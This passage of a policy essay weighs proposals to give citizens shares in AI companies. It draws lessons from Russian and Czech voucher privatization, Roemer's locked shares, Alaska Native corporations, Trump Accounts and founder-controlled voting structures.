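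American law makes this harder, but Congress could still reduce what people gain from their shares in less visible ways, such as taxing the dividends or counting the shares when deciding who qualifies for other help. Since 1989, Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, has excluded most individuals with more than $2,000 in savings. A disabled person who received $5,000 of AI shares would have to sell most of them or lose the benefit, unless Congress exempted the shares.

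### What Russians and Czechs did with their vouchers

Between October 1992 and early 1993, about 144 million Russians, nearly the whole population, collected a privatization voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. They could use it to bid for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. The auctions ran until mid-1994 and covered more than 14,000 companies.

Many people sold immediately. Prices rose more than twentyfold in 1992, wages often came late, and a voucher sold for as little as $4 on the street. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the program, estimated that auction prices implied a total value of less than $12 billion for all of Russian industry. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports that people who received shares in valuable companies often sold them quickly for "kopecks on the ruble".

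Control went mainly to managers. In most companies, the staff chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares on favorable terms, and managers then bought shares from workers or pressured them to vote as told. The best-known fortunes came from a separate deal in 1995 and 1996, when the government pledged large stakes in oil and metals companies to banks in return for loans. It didn't repay the loans, and it let the bankers acquire the shares in auctions they largely controlled. One group got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. The voucher program was only partly responsible for the rise of the oligarchs, but it had left no group of small shareholders strong enough to resist them.

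Czechoslovakia tried to prevent the early sales. In the first wave, in 1992, about 8.5 million adults bought a book of coupons for roughly a week's average pay. After the country split in 1993, about six million Czechs took part in a second wave that ended in 1994. Each book held 1,000 points, which people could bid for shares in state companies but couldn't sell for money.

Czech citizens could hand their points to an investment fund, though, and most did. Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds, which had no connection to the university, promised people ten times their money after a year. Funds received about 72% of the points in the first wave and 64% in the second. Banks in which the state still held large stakes had founded many of the biggest funds. The law placed only weak limits on dealings between a fund, its managers and the companies it owned. Some managers sold assets cheaply to their own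 businesses, a practice Czechs call "tunneling", and the citizens' shares lost their value. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. The ban on selling points kept millions of people as owners on paper, but a few fund groups controlled the companies.

Americans holding listed shares under Bridgewater's plan would have protections that Russians with vouchers lacked. The Russians had no reliable accounts to read and no market price to compare with an offer on the street. Listed American companies publish audited accounts, and their shareholders can look up the share price on a phone, sell at it within seconds, and sue directors who strip the company of assets. These protections are weaker for an AI company whose shares don't trade publicly.

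But a fair price doesn't remove the reasons for selling. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey, 37% of adults said they wouldn't cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent. British experience also suggests that spreading shares widely isn't enough to spread wealth. Margaret Thatcher's government sold shares in state companies to the public at attractive prices, and the number of shareholders rose from about 3 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1991. Individuals' portion of the stock market still fell, from 28% in 1981 to about 20% a decade later, because most of the new owners held very little.

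### Shares that people can't sell

In his 1994 book *A Future for Socialism*, the economist John Roemer proposed permanently banning people from selling their shares for cash. Under his plan, the state gives every adult the same number of coupons, which people exchange for shares in companies or in funds that hold company shares. They can trade these shares for others at prices in coupons, but they can't give them away. Shareholders receive dividends in cash. When they die, their shares return to the state, which issues coupons to people who have just reached adulthood.

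Roemer wanted to stop the poor from selling their shares to the rich, partly because concentrated ownership can harm everyone else. Suppose a factory would make an extra $1 million by polluting a river. Someone who owns 10% of it gains $100,000 and can live elsewhere, so that owner votes to pollute. If ten million people own the factory equally, each gains only ten cents, and the many who drink the water have reason to vote against polluting. In discussing AI, Trammell and Ho note that people could buy shares with a UBI, so a government needs a reason to give out shares instead. One possible reason, they say, is that very concentrated capital might give its owners too much political power.

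Roemer's ban would need strict enforcement. A company could sell its machines and pay out the proceeds as dividends, which would turn its shares into cash. A moneylender could offer a shareholder $2,000 today in exchange for a promise of all future dividends.

A lock-up period is a milder restriction. Congress used one in 1971, when it settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by creating corporations and giving about 80,000 people shares in them. Most received 100 shares, which they could not sell for twenty years. As the deadline approached, many Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress changed the law in early 1988 so that the ban on sales would continue unless a corporation's own shareholders voted to end it. The ban kept ownership in Native hands, and many shareholders wanted the extension, but the change also shows that Congress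 can alter the rules for shares people already have. Children born after the 1971 law received no shares unless they inherited them or the corporation chose to issue more.

### Trump Accounts

The United States now has a much larger version of locked ownership. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have a Trump Account, and the government adds $1,000 for US citizens born from 2025 through 2028. The account is in the child's name, but parents control it until the child is 18, according to Fox Business' *More than 4 million children enrolled in Trump Accounts savings program*. The money goes into a low-cost fund that tracks American shares. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year.

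Normally, nobody can withdraw money until the year the child turns 18. From then on, most of the rules for ordinary retirement accounts apply. Withdrawals before age 59½ usually bring a 10% penalty on top of income tax, with exceptions for costs such as college and a first home.

The IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026) gave the total at the end of March. By late July, three weeks after contributions began, the total had passed 7 million, or about a tenth of American children, and the accounts held over $1.5 billion. Cal State LA's *$1.5 Billion Deposited in Child Retirement Accounts* (2026), which cites the Treasury, reports that about 1.7 million of these children qualified for the $1,000. That would be around 30% of the babies born since January 2025. Gore (2026), in *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*, gives a lower figure,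 1 million claims, which is the same number the IRS had announced in March.

On either figure, most eligible babies had not yet received their money, because parents have to sign them up. Families that don't sign up probably include many that own no other shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 86% of participants came from families earning less than $200,000, but a large majority of American families earn less than that. A government that wanted everyone to own shares would do better to open the accounts automatically.

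Private contributions will also make the accounts very unequal. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* quotes a projection by the brokerage Schwab that an account with the initial $1,000 plus the maximum family contribution every year could reach about $191,000 by age 18 at 6% annual growth. At the same rate, the $1,000 alone would grow to about $2,850. Michael and Susan Dell have promised $250 each to older children in areas where the median income is $150,000 or less, but this narrows the gap only slightly.

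### A locked share doesn't pay the rent

The lock prevents parents from spending a child's savings in an emergency, even one that also affects the child. A clerk who loses a job in 2028 can't use their three-year-old's account to keep the family's apartment.

Suppose a worker has received $1,750 of shares, the most that Bridgewater's tax might pay for, in each of the last five years and now has about $9,000 of them. The shares pay out 4% a year. The worker then loses their job and is out of work for six months.

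| Rule | Money available over the six months | Shares left |
|---|---|---|
| Free to sell | $9,000 | None |
| May sell one-third | $3,120, including dividends | $6,000 |
| No sales | $180 in dividends | $9,000 |
| Cash payments instead of shares | $875 | None, unless the worker had saved earlier payments |

Shares that the worker can sell help more in this emergency than the cash plan, because five years of benefits have built up. But they help only once, and only if the worker hasn't already sold them to fix a car. Locked shares are nearly useless for paying the rent. No rule gives the worker the full $9,000 both now and later, so a government has to decide which need the shares should meet.

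Gelbwaser and colleagues propose personal "rainy-day funds" as a middle way. In countries where households already save a lot, they suggest letting people withdraw part of their long-term savings early, such as a third, but only when the government declares a significant and prolonged rise in unemployment. Workers who found new jobs might then contribute more for a while to refill their accounts. Gelbwaser and colleagues expect this to work best if AI raises unemployment moderately and most people eventually find other work.

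The paper's figures show why saving alone isn't enough. In most of the 12 countries with data, the poorest fifth of households spend more than they earn. Forcing them to save would cut their spending on necessities, so the paper favors subsidies or tax relief to help them build up savings. It places the United States among the countries with relatively high savings and weak social protection, but that savings figure is an average, and the paper estimates that the richest tenth of Americans hold nearly 80% of household wealth.

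The trigger for withdrawals also gives politicians back some of the power Jensen wants to take from them. A government could delay declaring an unemployment emergency to avoid looking bad, or declare one just before an election. Public pressure can also lead governments to allow early withdrawals. In 2020 Australia let people affected by the pandemic take up to A$20,000 from their compulsory pension accounts, and about three million people withdrew more than A$36 billion. Many of them needed the money, but it was meant for their retirement.

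Politicians would have less say over payouts if a personal event, such as losing a job, triggered them. American Banker's *Here's how to prevent AI from creating a permanent underclass* proposes accounts that would work like 401(k)s, the retirement plans many American employers offer. Those plans often allow loans and hardship withdrawals. The proposal would raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 31% and put about $735 per person into the accounts in the first year. After one year, a worker who lost a job would have enough to cover about two weeks of rent at $1,500 a month.

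### Does owning shares change how people vote?

Jensen also claims that shares give people a greater part in the economy. Jha and Shayo tested a similar idea in Israel, where they randomly assigned financial assets to voters before the March 2015 election to see whether exposure to markets would change their views on peace with the Palestinians.

Jha and Shayo recruited 1,681 Jewish Israelis and screened out those who gave incomplete or careless answers. They randomly assigned 1,036 of the remaining 1,345 to receive assets and 309 to a control group. The assets were worth about $50 or $100 and either tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares or came as vouchers for buying shares. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to 10% of their holdings, and they lost that 10% if they didn't enter a decision. The researchers set the limit with Russia in mind, to stop people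 from selling everything immediately.

The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys that participants didn't connect with the investments. Of the 840 people who took up the offer, only one mentioned the elections when asked what the study was about. This makes it unlikely that people gave answers they thought the researchers wanted.

In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were skeptical of peace talks, and 25% voted for left-wing parties, which supported the talks. The assets lowered the right-wing vote by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left-wing vote by 4 to 6. The effect was at least as strong among people who no longer held the assets on election day, so they weren't just voting to protect an investment. They had apparently come to see the conflict as a greater risk to the economy. The assets still affected voting intentions a year later, and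 $50 in assets had almost as much effect as $100.

This is strong evidence that even a small shareholding can change how people think about politics, but weaker evidence for Bridgewater's plan. Participants had to follow prices and make a decision every week, whereas a child with a Trump Account, or an adult with locked shares, can ignore the market for years. The experiment also doesn't show how AI shares would change people's views. Owners might worry more about a disaster that could wipe out the industry, or they might oppose safety rules that lower profits. In Israel, owning assets didn't turn people against business and, if anything, moved their views on economic policy slightly to the right.

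### Votes in companies that founders control

In a company, votes go with shares, and some shares carry more votes than others. If a company has 100 shares, and its founders hold 15 with ten votes each while the other 85 carry one vote each, the founders have 150 of the 235 votes.

| | Portion of the company | Votes | Portion of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 15% | 150 | 64% |
| Citizens | 20% | 20 | 9% |
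| Other investors | 65% | 65 | 28% |

Citizens own more of the company than its founders but have about a seventh as many votes. Even if they bought every ordinary share, the founders could still outvote them. Meta is close to this example, since Mark Zuckerberg held about 13% of its shares and about 61% of the votes in 2025. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, and a government that bought those would get citizens dividends but no say in the company.

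Leading AI developers have limited shareholders' power in other ways. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Both arrangements are meant to stop the companies from putting profit ahead of safety, but they also mean that citizens who owned shares would have little say in how the companies are run.

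Nvidia has ordinary voting shares and no controlling founder, so citizens' votes would count for more there. But even if 260 million adults owned 20% of the company, each would hold less than a billionth of it, so they could affect the outcome only by voting together. If citizens held their shares through an index fund, as children do in Trump Accounts, the fund's manager would normally vote on their behalf.

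The public fund proposed by the Office of Senator Sanders would solve this by voting all its shares as a block. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) casts doubt on whether a fund would use its votes for the public's benefit, citing American public pension funds, whose legal duty to earn returns overwhelms any wish to steer the companies they own. The Sanders bill partly answers this objection by giving its commission other legal duties, but a commission that paid yearly dividends would still feel pressure to earn them.

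The blog would pursue the two goals separately, taxing AI to share the money and building publicly run AI models as an alternative to the companies' products. A public model could influence the industry without any shareholder votes if enough people used it. But the tax revenue would go through the yearly budget, and Congress would decide how much of it reached households.
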